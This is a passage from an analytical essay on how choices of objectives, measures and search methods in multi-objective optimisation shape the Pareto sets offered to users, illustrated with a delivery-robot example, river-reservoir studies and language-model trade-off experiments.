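The names of these sets are a less reliable guide. Deschamps and colleagues found that some papers use "Pareto coverage set" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although their methods can find only convex coverage sets. They classify PD-MORL as one of these convex methods, while the review by Michailidis and colleagues describes it as approximating the Pareto front. A school that relied on the review might expect the set to include C, but it would not if Deschamps and colleagues are right.

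Researchers mention the expectation criterion less often than its effects justify. Hayes and colleagues say that multi-objective reinforcement learning usually uses the utility of expected returns and that the expected utility of returns is badly understudied there, though it is more common in game theory. One reason is that many learning algorithms calculate a policy's value by adding what the agent has already collected to what it can still expect, which does not work for a utility like the school's. Whether a fast second half is worth anything to the school depends on how safe the first half was.

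In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) aim to serve any increasing utility, not just weighted sums. They train one network that takes a user's preferences as input and applies a smoothed Tchebycheff function to the policy's expected returns. For an idealised case with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each preference input leads to exactly one point on the Pareto front, that every point on the front can be reached this way, and that nearby inputs lead to nearby points.

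The policies in this analysis may act at random, so the front includes everything that mixing can achieve on average. If the robot's developer also allowed random policies, her front would include the mixture that averages 6.6 for speed and 6 for safety. That mixture dominates C, so C would no longer belong to the Pareto set. Another developer with the same five candidates who allowed only policies that act predictably would return C. Both could correctly say that they had returned a Pareto coverage set, but only the second developer's set would include a policy that meets the school's minimum on every trip at a speed of 4.

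## Which objectives are counted

Both of those developers return sets for users who care only about speed and safety. Suppose the robot films its surroundings as it drives, some policies keep far less footage of passers-by than others, and a third column lists each policy's privacy score based on this.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 |
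| D | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 4 |

B still beats D on speed and safety, but it is seven points worse on privacy, so it no longer dominates D. No other policy dominates D either. The developer removed D when she was comparing only speed and safety, so she has to put it back now that privacy is included.

### The weight of a missing column

Suppose a user puts weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on speed, safety and privacy. B's lead over D is then

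$$2w_1 + w_2 - 7w_3$$

A developer with only the first two columns removes D whatever its privacy score. That choice is justified for a gap in privacy of any size only if privacy has zero weight.

The user cannot raise the weight on privacy afterwards by completing the two-column ordering herself, because all 60 strict completions rank B above D. When privacy is included as a third column, dominance ranks no pair, so all 120 strict rankings are open. Leaving out privacy rules out half of them, including all 24 that put D first.

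A user may know about the cameras from elsewhere. Suppose she puts half the weight on privacy and a quarter each on speed and safety. D is worth 7 to her, E 4.75, A and B 4.25, and C 4. If she uses the two-column table and weights its columns equally, she picks B. If she then learns the privacy scores of the four policies on offer, she switches to E and gains half a point. D would give her another 2.25 points, but it has been removed from the options, and she can't recover it by learning more about the other four.

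An omitted objective can still do well by luck. A slow robot is probably also quiet, so a user who picks E for its safety may get a quieter robot too. But how quiet it is then depends on how much she cares about safety.

### The cost of a longer list

Adding more objectives is the obvious remedy, but it soon brings nearly every policy into the Pareto set. New objectives can add policies to the set, and they never remove one unless two policies had identical scores on every earlier objective. For Q to dominate P after the addition, Q must be at least as good as P on all the old objectives. If their old scores differ anywhere, Q was already better on one of them, so it already dominated P.

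If 1,000 policies have random, independent scores for speed and safety, about 7.5 of them will be undominated on average. When the policies are sorted from fastest to slowest, the one in place $k$ is undominated if it is the safest of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The average is the sum of these probabilities, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/1000$.

The same sorting works for more objectives. The policy in place $k$ is undominated if none of the policies before it dominates it on the remaining objectives. If $K_{n,d}$ is the average number of undominated policies among $n$, with $d$ objectives, then $K_{n,1}$ is 1 and

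$$K_{n,d} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{K_{k,\,d-1}}{k} \;\sim\; \frac{(\ln n)^{d-1}}{(d-1)!}$$

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the approximation on the right, which becomes accurate as the number of policies grows and the number of objectives stays fixed. With 1,000 policies, the approximation is 6.9 for two objectives, which is close, but 99 for ten objectives, which is much too low. The figures below therefore come from the exact sum.

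| Objectives | Undominated policies out of 1,000, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | more than 999 |

Ilienko and Jin prove that almost no policies are dominated once the number of objectives passes about 2.885 ln *n*, which is roughly 20 for 1,000 policies. Under their assumptions, a system with one objective for each of Schwartz's ten basic values would return about three-quarters of the 1,000 policies.

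Real scores are not independent, and conflict between objectives makes the undominated set larger. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, report that when high scores on one objective tend to go with low scores on another, the number of undominated points can grow like $n^{1-1/d}$. With two objectives that is the square root of $n$, or about 32 for 1,000 policies, ignoring the constant factor. If some policies are better at everything, the set will be smaller than the table suggests.

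*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys tools for exploring Pareto sets. It says that five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, and that analysing the trade-offs can be overwhelming with only three or four.

So the developer has to make the judgement somewhere. By using only two columns, she made part of it early, because leaving out privacy treated it as worthless. Adding privacy as a third column excludes nothing, but her users then get the same list she started with and no advice about it.

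### What "redundant" means

Some engineers use algorithms to reduce the number of objectives. Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) observe that extra objectives can make more solutions incomparable and the human choice more complex, and ask whether all the objectives are necessary. *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2009) presents exact and approximate algorithms that drop objectives while preserving as much as possible of the dominance structure (which options dominate which). An objective is redundant in this sense if dropping it leaves that structure unchanged.

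Removing any one of the robot's three columns changes the Pareto set. Without privacy the set is A, B, C and E, without safety it is A and D, and without speed it is D and E.

If an added punctuality column happens to rank the five policies in the same order as speed, the developer can safely drop it. A hospital that cares about punctuality but not speed will still find the policy it prefers in the set, though it needs to know that the speed column stands for both. This holds only for these five policies. If the developer later trains a robot that drives fast but often arrives at the wrong time, punctuality will no longer be redundant.

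Whether an objective is redundant therefore doesn't show how important it is. This matters more when no column is strictly redundant and the developer wants to drop one anyway. Dropping speed creates six new dominance rankings, dropping safety four, and dropping privacy only one. If she wants to create as few new rankings as possible, she would drop privacy and lose D as a result. The arithmetic doesn't favor speed or privacy, but she chose to count every new ranking equally.

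### Objectives as constraints

A developer can also remove an objective by turning it into a rule. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a "values-driven constraint" if it requires decisions to meet an ethical or social standard.

Suppose the robot's developer requires a privacy score of at least 3 and shows the user only speed and safety. B is excluded because its privacy score is too low, so it no longer dominates anything, and the user receives A, C, D and E. No amount of speed can make up for a privacy score below 3. Once an option meets the requirement, its privacy score has no further effect, and the user cannot see that D's is three times A's.

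The order of the steps also matters. If the developer removes dominated policies before applying the privacy rule, D is removed because B dominates it, and the rule then removes B. The user is left with A, C and E, even though D is the best policy for privacy and the rule forbids the policy that dominated it.

A rule can be the right choice. If the law bans filming people's faces, the developer should not offer a courier the option of ignoring it. Lawmakers have made that value judgement deliberately and in public, which is different from an engineer setting a limit for convenience.

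Rules inside the model can narrow the options even when the objective they affect is still counted. Sunil, Singh and Molakala (2024), in *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multipurpose reservoirs*, studied the Nagarjuna Sagar dam in southern India, which supplies irrigation, household water and hydropower. They computed two Pareto sets with the same four objectives, including how reliably the dam leaves enough water in the river for wildlife. In one, the model follows the regional rule and meets the demand for water first, then hydropower, then the river's needs. In the other, it meets the river's needs first.

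| Range across the Pareto set | Water demand first | River first |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the river's minimum flow | 63–80% | 86–99% |
| Yearly shortfall in water supply (million m³) | 17.6–340 | 47–1,063 |
| Yearly hydropower (GWh) | 3,408–3,650 | 3,452–3,703 |

A water board that receives the first set cannot get above 80%, however much weight it gives the river. The order of release fixed that limit before anyone saw a trade-off, much as growth was an input to the climate scenarios. Sunil and colleagues conclude that putting the river first does not significantly compromise the other objectives. The hydropower results support this, but the worst shortfall in water supply triples, which a farmer might consider significant.

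### Who can name the objectives

If the list has to be short, the users could write it themselves. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people do this. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then picked out the relevant objectives from a master list of about thirty and matched these against their own lists. Two of the three groups considered the choice of a business school, which they had already made. The third was still choosing a summer internship.

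| Decision | Usable responses | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time business degree | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive business degree | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every group, the students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The missed objectives included important ones. In the executive group, 35% had failed to list the objective they ranked first a week later. The internship group rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed. That group had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but did no better.

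The internship group gave a rating of only 2.9 to a made-up objective that nobody had mentioned, which is some evidence that people don't just tick whatever a researcher puts in front of them. Bond and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in that they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

People who write lists for others also miss things. The researchers prepared their first master list by brainstorming and talking to former students, and it did not include a school's ranking. They added ranking after several participants wrote it in.

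The same paper describes how Keeney, one of the researchers, interviewed twelve executives of a new software company, Seagate Software, for about an hour each and let them revise the results. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which the group then endorsed as the company's aims. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Combining the lists helped a great deal, but all twelve were insiders, and only one named any objective to do with society at large, although society was among the topics Keeney had prepared.

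The robot's users may well do the same. A courier firm that writes its own list of objectives will probably think of speed and cost, and might recognise privacy as an objective if someone suggested it. But the people most likely to suggest it are those the robot films, who are not customers.

### Learning a society's values from a given list

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) leave much more of the work to the people concerned. Their algorithm shows each person pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and asks which trajectory better serves a named value, such as safety, and which one the person prefers overall.

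The algorithm uses the first kind of answer to learn a reward for each value, shared by everyone, and the second kind to learn each person's weights. It also groups people with similar weights and trains a policy for each group. So the developer no longer decides what "safety" means in practice or how much it counts.

The researchers, however, name the values themselves. In a simulated car the values are achievement, safety and comfort, and in a simulated fire they are professionalism and proximity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat identifying which values matter to a society as a separate step, which their algorithm does not attempt.

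The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and that a weighted sum describes each person's preferences. Grouping people is a further compromise. In the car test, 28 simulated agents had 14 different sets of weights, and the algorithm placed the agents in four to six groups. The resulting model matched about 91% of the agents' overall preferences on comparisons not used to train it, but only 75% of their judgements about comfort. No real people took part, so the tests cannot show whether a real society agrees about meanings as closely as the method requires.

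Suppose the robot's developer used this method with speed and safety as the named values. Someone who dislikes cameras says she prefers D's trips to B's. No positive weights on speed and safety can explain her answer, so the algorithm would count it as an error. A developer who looked into such errors might discover that a value was missing, but one who only wanted a high average would have little reason to look.

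### Whether revising the list is enough

Defenders of deferral reply that the list of objectives can be revised. Osika and colleagues point out that separate objectives are easier to change than a single combined formula, which an engineer has to rebuild whenever someone adds or removes a goal. For example, if a residents' group complains about the cameras, the robot's developer can score all five policies for privacy and compute a new Pareto set in an afternoon.

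She can do this only if she kept D and its footage records, and even then she has D only by luck. She trained all five policies for speed and safety, so training may never have produced a policy that is nearly as fast as B and much more private. To find one, she would have to train again with privacy as an objective.

Somebody must also notice that privacy is missing. Prompting people helps somewhat. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then tried again with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they first listed 9.6 of the 21.9 objectives they eventually called relevant. With the headings they added 2.9, almost as important as the first ones, and still missed 9.4. Some of the gain may have come from the second try rather than the headings.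 In a larger experiment with 158 business students, those who had headings from the start listed 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those without. Giving people four sample objectives made no reliable difference, which suggests that a developer gains little by showing users her own columns and asking "anything else?"

Software might be able to detect objectives that were left out. *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* defines a hidden objective as one that the decision maker uses to judge solutions but the algorithm does not optimise. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) describes a method for finding such objectives while a person ranks solutions. The method uses feature selection, a statistical technique, to identify which of many recorded quantities best predict the person's rankings. On synthetic problems,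 it improved the final solutions and reduced the computing needed.

Feature selection can pick privacy only if somebody has already thought to record it and the examples vary in privacy. The four policies that are undominated in the two-column table have privacy scores of 3, 2, 3 and 4, so a user's rankings of them would reveal little about how much she minds the cameras. Including D, which scores 9, would reveal a good deal more, so the developer has a reason to show people some dominated policies while still deciding which objectives to count.

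## How each objective is measured

After choosing her objectives, a developer still has to turn each one into a number. Suppose the robot's developer goes back to speed and safety, and the city asks her to report safety as pass or fail, with a pass mark of 6.

| Policy | Speed | Safety score | Pass mark 6 | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | fail | yes |
| B | 8 | 5 | fail | no: A is faster |
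| C | 4 | 6 | pass | yes |
| D | 6 | 4 | fail | no: A is faster |
| E | 1 | 10 | pass | no: C is faster |

The robots behave as before, but the Pareto set has shrunk from A, B, C and E to A and C. The school that wants the fastest robot with a score of at least 6 can still choose C. The hospital loses E. The florist, who weights speed and safety equally, loses B and would now do best with A, so their robot's safety score falls from 5 to 1.

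With any pass mark above 1 and up to 10, the set contains A and the fastest policy that passes. That policy is B for marks up to 5, C for marks above 5 and up to 6, and E for higher marks. Whoever sets the mark therefore settles most of the trade-off by deciding which of B, C and E the user can have.

### Pass marks in practice

Sunil and colleagues used a measure of this kind for the river below the Nagarjuna Sagar dam. Each day counts as a success if the dam releases at least a minimum flow, and the policy's score is the percentage of successful days. But experts disagree about the minimum. Smakhtin and Anputhas's method requires 10,164 million cubic metres a year, while India's environment ministry standards require 2,174 million.

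Sunil and colleagues optimised for the higher minimum flow and then compared two policies. Under the policy that put the river first, monsoon flow met the minimum in 97% of simulated inflow sequences, compared with only 41.6% under the policy that put water users first. By the ministry's standard, both policies did well in most months, and the second fell short only in July and August. When the researchers raised the minimum from 30% to 80% of the river's average flow and searched again, the median water shortage under river-first policies rose from 709 to 2,402 million cubic metres a year. How much farmers seem to lose by protecting the river therefore depends heavily on the choice of minimum flow.

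A pass-or-fail judgement can also make two objectives look more opposed than they need to be. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its language models to sort requests into safe ones, which they answered fully, and unsafe ones, which they refused. This worked badly for questions that could come from either a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each answer's safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 1 and used the product as the reward. A full answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a general answer without dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

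OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The model with graded training was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on the others, and more helpful when its answers were safe. The new method also judged the answer instead of the request, so grading may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI still had to define what counted as unsafe. Its revised policy on illicit behaviour draws the line at answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm.

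### Changes that leave the set alone

Many changes of measure make no difference to the Pareto set. Call a rescaling $g$ strictly increasing if a higher score always becomes a higher new score. Then for any two policies with scores $v_i$ and $v'_i$ on objective $i$,

$$g(v_i) \ge g(v'_i) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad v_i \ge v'_i$$

Applying a strictly increasing function to an objective's scores leaves every comparison on that objective unchanged, so dominance is unchanged too. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) gives this as a short lemma for two objectives, and *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) proves it for problems with constraints. The robot's developer can score safety out of 100, square it or take its logarithm, and she will still return A, B, C and E. This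 counts in favour of deferral, because she has to rank the policies on each objective but need not decide whether going from 5 to 6 matters as much as going from 9 to 10.

A pass mark is not strictly increasing, because it gives scores of 1 and 5 the same result. A cap is not strictly increasing either. If the developer treats anything above 6 as safe enough, E's 10 becomes a 6, C dominates E, and only A, B and C remain in the Pareto set. Coarse rounding can also remove options from the set.

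Even a harmless rescaling can change which policy is later chosen from the set. Suppose the developer squares the safety scores, which become 1 for A, 25 for B, 36 for C and 100 for E. A user who weights the columns equally would have picked B before and now picks E. A compromise chosen by an automatic rule can change too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rule from bargaining theory, selects the option that gives each objective an equal share of its possible improvement. A simple version for a short list picks the policy whose smaller share is largest. On the original scale, B gets 78% of the possible improvement in speed and 44% in safety, while C gets 33% and 56%, so the rule picks B. After squaring, B's share for safety drops to 24%, and the rule picks C.

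*The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) warns that participants could be tempted to rescale their objectives for this purpose. It proposes a version of the solution that stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling. Someone could still bias that version by adding many candidates to the list that do well on one objective, if they knew where to find them. Rescaling can also matter earlier, during the search. Experiments in *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions* (2026) examine how such changes affect how well a standard algorithm finds the front, even though the front stays the same.

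### Averages and worst cases

The lemma covers rescaling a policy's final score, but not rescaling the result of each trip before averaging. In the earlier case, B's safety score is 5.5 on nine trips in ten and 0.5 on the other, while the other policies' scores never vary. The developer could average the scores, convert each score $s$ into a risk of $1/s$ and average the risks, or report the worst trip's score.

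| Measure of safety | B | D | Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (higher is better) | 5 | 4 | A, B, C, E |
| Average risk (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.25 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Worst trip (higher is better) | 0.5 | 4 | A, C, D, E |

All three measures use the same trips. Converting scores to risks keeps the order of any two trips but reverses the order of B and D. Reporting only each option's worst trip removes B from the Pareto set, because A is faster and never scores below 1.

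The worst score the developer reports also depends on how many trips she observes. If she observes ten, she has a 35% chance of missing B's bad trip and reporting 5.5 as B's worst score.

### Floods at Hanoi

*Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017), a study of the Red River in Vietnam, shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers looked for ways to run the four largest reservoirs upstream of Hanoi. Full reservoirs generate more electricity and store water for farms, while emptier ones have room to catch a flood before it reaches the city, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high. The researchers expressed the same three concerns (hydropower, water supply and flood protection) in four ways.

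| Formulation | Simulations | Hydropower and water supply | Floods at Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | Average within each run, then the worst run | Average daily penalty within each run, then the worst run |
| Worst 1% | 1,000 runs of one year | Average within each year, then the worst first percentile | Highest water level and recovery time, each at the worst first percentile |
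| Average | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years | Highest level as in the worst 1%; average recovery time |
| Average and variability | 1,000 runs of one year | As above, plus the year-to-year variation in hydropower | As above |

Quinn and colleagues designed the worst-case formulation for a highly cautious operator because Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, especially for floods. The formulation's flood penalty starts when the river at Hanoi passes the first alarm level of 6 metres, rises linearly until the second alarm level of 11.25 metres, and then climbs very steeply.

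They computed an approximate Pareto set for each formulation. Then they tested every policy with 100 times as many simulation runs (5,000 lasting 20 years and 100,000 lasting one year) and scored it by the measures of all four formulations.

The cautious formulation turned out to favour hydropower. Its policies did well on hydropower by every formulation's measure, but several let the 100-year flood, the level the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, rise above the dikes. The policies from the worst-1% formulation kept that flood within the dikes in both sets of simulations. They produced less electricity, but they also had low penalties on the worst-case formulation's flood measure, which they were not optimised for.

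The problem came from averaging the daily penalties before taking the worst case. A 20-year run has 7,300 days, so one disastrous day with a penalty of 7,300 adds as much to the average as a penalty of 1 every day. Averaging in dry years can therefore hide a catastrophe, and a policy with many small floods can score the same as one with a few terrible ones. The steep part of the penalty was meant to prevent this but mostly made the scores unstable. In the larger simulations, almost every policy's worst-case penalty rose, and some policies that had looked poor overtook others that had looked good.

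The other three formulations also rejected any policy whose 100-year flood exceeded the dikes, and some of the difference in protection may come from that limit. The worst-case formulation had no such limit, but this too resulted from how the researchers measured flooding. Their penalty had no meaningful unit, so nobody could say what size of penalty was acceptable.

A planner with the worst-case set could not have corrected the problem by choosing carefully from it. Quinn and colleagues picked three policies from that set (the best for floods, the best for hydropower and a compromise) and estimated the probability of each water level at Hanoi through the year. The probabilities were similar for all three, and resembled those for the best hydropower policy in the worst-1% set. The same three kinds of policy from the worst-1% set differed visibly. The best flood policy in the worst-1% set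 let the river pass 6 metres more often than the best flood policy in the worst-case set, but let it pass 11.25 metres or overtop the dikes less often. Overtopping was rare under both.

The compromise policies show how this happened. The policy from the worst-case set kept the large reservoirs full for electricity and relied on a smaller one to catch floods. When the large reservoirs filled up, they had to spill, sometimes while the smaller one still had space, and the river at Hanoi rose suddenly. The policy from the worst-1% set released water earlier, and water overtopped the dikes only when all the reservoirs were full.

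This happened even though stakeholders supplied the alarm levels and the shape of the flood penalty, and Vietnam's committee for flood and storm control suggested the function itself. Quinn and colleagues say that such participation helps establish what people want but doesn't guarantee effective policies, because people can't tell in advance which formula will express their attitude to risk. They found the flaw by comparing formulations. A planner with only the worst-case set would have seen a normal-looking range of trade-offs and policies that seemed acceptable.

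### Conflicts that come from the measure

A measure can hide a trade-off, as at Hanoi, but it can also create one. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked when a language model can improve on two objectives at once and when users need a dial to choose between them. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, which made eight settings because verbosity can count for or against a response.

 

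Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez took two measurements meant to predict the outcome. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs for which the two objectives favour different answers. The correlation shows whether a starting model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the second objective. They then trained models with different weights on helpfulness and counted the weights at which both scores improved on the starting model's.

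| Second objective | Who rated the data | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | people | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | people | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | people | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer is better | people | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity, shorter is better | people | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 |
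| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |

The predictions were roughly right for the human-rated data. In the GPT-4-rated data, high correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but the second score fell at every weight. A developer who stopped at this result might have told users that they had to give up some honesty to get more help.

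The trained models had also become long-winded. On the honesty pair, the starting model averaged 234 words per answer and the trained models roughly 790 to 900, and more than 90% of the trained models' answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers from the same models with a setting that discourages repetition. Average length fell by 59% across the three GPT-4-rated pairs, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Average scores for honesty, instruction-following and helpfulness now exceeded the starting model's at every weight, though honesty did so by less than 0.02. Truthfulness stayed below its starting score, so the conflict involving truthfulness may be real.

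Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They used one older model with seven billion parameters for each dataset, which is small by current standards. A reward model trained partly on the same datasets did all the scoring. Discouraging repetition also changed the content of the answers, so either the answers improved or the reward model penalises repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent evaluator would be needed to tell which.

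A dial between helpfulness and correctness would have been unnecessary. The model trained with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness averaged 0.702 for helpfulness and 0.706 for correctness, and the other four models scored lower on both. By these averages, the Pareto set has one member, and a user who turned the dial towards helpfulness would have got a less helpful model. Tsoi and Dönmez remark that where objectives reinforce each other, "offering a dial would be a false choice".

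### Errors and judgements

Someone who believes that a Pareto set defers the value choice may say that this is just bad measurement. On their view, the formula was poor and better engineering would fix it, and nobody in Hanoi valued electricity above the dikes.

One way to test this reply is to imagine that everyone knows exactly what each policy would do and how often. If they could still disagree about the measure, it contains a value judgement; otherwise, their earlier disagreement was about facts.

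The reply is right about much of the Red River case. The ministry wanted protection from severe floods, the formula did not provide it, and larger simulations revealed this without anyone changing their values. The reply is also right about the repetitive answers, if independent raters can establish whether they are worse, and about the robot developer who misses B's bad trip because she observed only ten trips.

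Other choices would survive perfect information:

- The Red River study squares each day's water shortage. One day with a shortage of 10 then counts as 100, and ten days with a shortage of 1 count as 10. Farmers who can survive one bad day but not a long dry spell could reasonably object, however well they knew the river.
- An operator can aim for high hydropower on average or in the worst 1% of years. Quinn and colleagues found that policies designed for the bad years gave up average output.
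- People who rated the verbosity of answers recorded how long-winded each one was. The conflict with helpfulness is 22.6% if longer is better and 77.4% if shorter is better, and no further ratings of length can show which direction is good.

Setting the minimum flow below Nagarjuna Sagar requires both facts and a value judgement. Ecologists could find out which species survive at each flow level, but not how large a water shortage farmers should accept to keep those species alive.

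Errors matter to the question of deferral even when they reflect nobody's values. The planner with the worst-case set could not get the flood protection that other formulations offered, whether a judgement or a mistake had removed it. Deciding how hard to look for mistakes is also partly a judgement of the kind Rudner described. Somebody had to decide that the check justified the 1.7 million hours of computing needed to optimise the other three Red River formulations.

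A developer can leave some of the judgement inside a measure to the user by splitting the measure into separate columns. Quinn and colleagues did this by replacing the flood penalty with the highest water level and the recovery time, which conflicted strongly. If the robot's developer reports both the average safety score and the worst trip, no policy dominates any other, and all five go to the user. The florist can then see that B's average of 5 includes bad trips. But the florist also has another column to weigh, and the developer has still chosen to report the worst trip rather than, for instance, the worst in a hundred.

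## Which policies are computed and shown

Even after the objectives and measures are settled, a user can select only from the policies that the developer finds and displays. The earlier proof guarantees a user her favourite among the policies on a fixed list. It doesn't cover policies that were never trained, or were trained but not shown. In a real project nobody knows the true Pareto set, so the developer can't check the computed set against it.

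The robot's two-column table has policies A at (10,1), B at (8,5), C at (4,6) and E at (1,10). It is small enough to show which policies different methods would miss.

### A grid of weights

The simplest way to search is to pick several weightings and train the best policy for each. Suppose the developer tries eleven weights on speed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. She gets E for every weight up to 0.4, B for 0.5 and 0.6, and A for the rest, so eleven training runs produce three policies. A finer grid would not find C, because C does not have the highest weighted sum at any weight. The school that requires a minimum safety score on every trip would therefore not be offered C.

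A badly placed grid of weights can also miss B. B is best only for weights between 5/12 and 2/3, so a developer who trains at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 gets E twice and A twice. The florist, with a weight of 0.5, then has to choose between E and A, each worth 5.5 to it, when B would have been worth 6.5.

Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced policies either. Suppose the developer could build a robot with any speed $s$ from 0 to 10, and that its safety would be

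$$t = 10 - 0.8s - 0.02s^2$$

Every robot on this curve is best for some weight. But each extra point of speed lowers safety by 0.8 to 1.2 points, so all the robots between the two extremes are best only for weights between about 0.44 and 0.55. The same eleven weights produce the slowest robot five times, the fastest five times, and one in between, with a speed of 5, once. A user who saw those three would think there was only one possible compromise.

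Other formulas can reach the policies that weighted sums miss. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, notes that suitable formulas based on target scores can represent the whole Pareto set, provided the solver finds the exact best answer each time. He expresses the general limit as an inequality. Let $F$ be the formulas that a system supports, $z^*(f)$ the scores of the option that the solver returns for formula $f$, $X$ all the feasible options, and $V$ the user's utility. Then

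$$\max_{f \in F} V(z^*(f)) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} V(z(x))$$

The left side is the most the user can get by choosing among the formulas, and the right side is the most that anyone could have given her. She may get less than that because the system lacks the right formula or because the solver returned a poor answer, and she can't tell which from the scores on her screen.

### Evolutionary search and its precision

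Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies and focus on developing the promising ones. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes one called PGMORL, which starts by training several policies at evenly spaced weights. It then uses their past results to predict which combinations of policy and weights would improve the front most, trains those, and stores every undominated policy in an archive. This can direct more training to the gaps that a fixed grid leaves, but somebody has to define what counts as improving the front.

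Archives can grow very large, so some evolutionary methods have a precision setting that ignores small differences in score. Suppose the robot's developer rounds every score down to a multiple of 4 before checking dominance. A becomes (8,0), B becomes (8,4), C becomes (4,4) and E becomes (0,8). B now dominates A and C, so the archive keeps only B and E. With multiples of 2, the archive would keep all four. The developer may have chosen 4 to save memory, but she has also decided that the difference between a speed of 8 and a speed of 10 doesn't matter, although the courier firm needs it.

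### One network, or a few merged models

A developer who trains one network that takes the weights as an input doesn't need to store a list of policies. The user can enter any weights, including ones that never came up in training, and the network supplies a policy. Kubo and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind typically rely on the unverified assumption that similar preferences lead to similar policies. That assumption can fail with weighted sums. The robot should run B at a weight of 0.66 on speed and A at 0.67, so the safety score should drop from 5 to 1 between them. A network that smooths over this jump may produce behaviour that nobody has evaluated.

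They prove that their own formula avoids such jumps in the idealised problems they analyse, but they don't extend the proof to neural networks. The formula also needs an upper bound on each objective's score, which is unknown in practice, so the developer has to estimate it from data.

Training a language model even a few times can be expensive, so Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways of reaching a new trade-off without further training. One uses the existing model whose trade-off weight is nearest to the user's. The other takes the two models with weights on either side of the user's and averages their adapters, the small sets of parameters that training added to the shared base model.

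For this test, they paired helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained a fine set of six models, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a coarse set with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. For comparison, they also trained models directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps below are average absolute differences in score from the directly trained models, excluding 0.5 because the coarse set already contains it.

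| Method | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Combined gap | Comparisons with no detected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 5 of 10 |
| Nearest model, fine set | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 2 of 10 |
| Nearest model, coarse set | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1 of 8 |

Merging comes closest overall, but it had a large helpfulness gap at a weight of 0.9. The nearest-model methods did worst at 0.1. The combined gap also averages two different scales as if a point on each mattered equally. A user who cared only about getting the intended helpfulness would do slightly better with the nearest model from the fine set.

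The nearest-model rule itself contains a small value judgement. Every target weight lies exactly halfway between two models in the fine set, and Tsoi and Dönmez broke ties in favour of the lower weight, so the rule always selected the model trained with more emphasis on harmlessness. That may well be the better way to err, but a user who set the dial to 0.7 would not know she was getting the 0.6 model.

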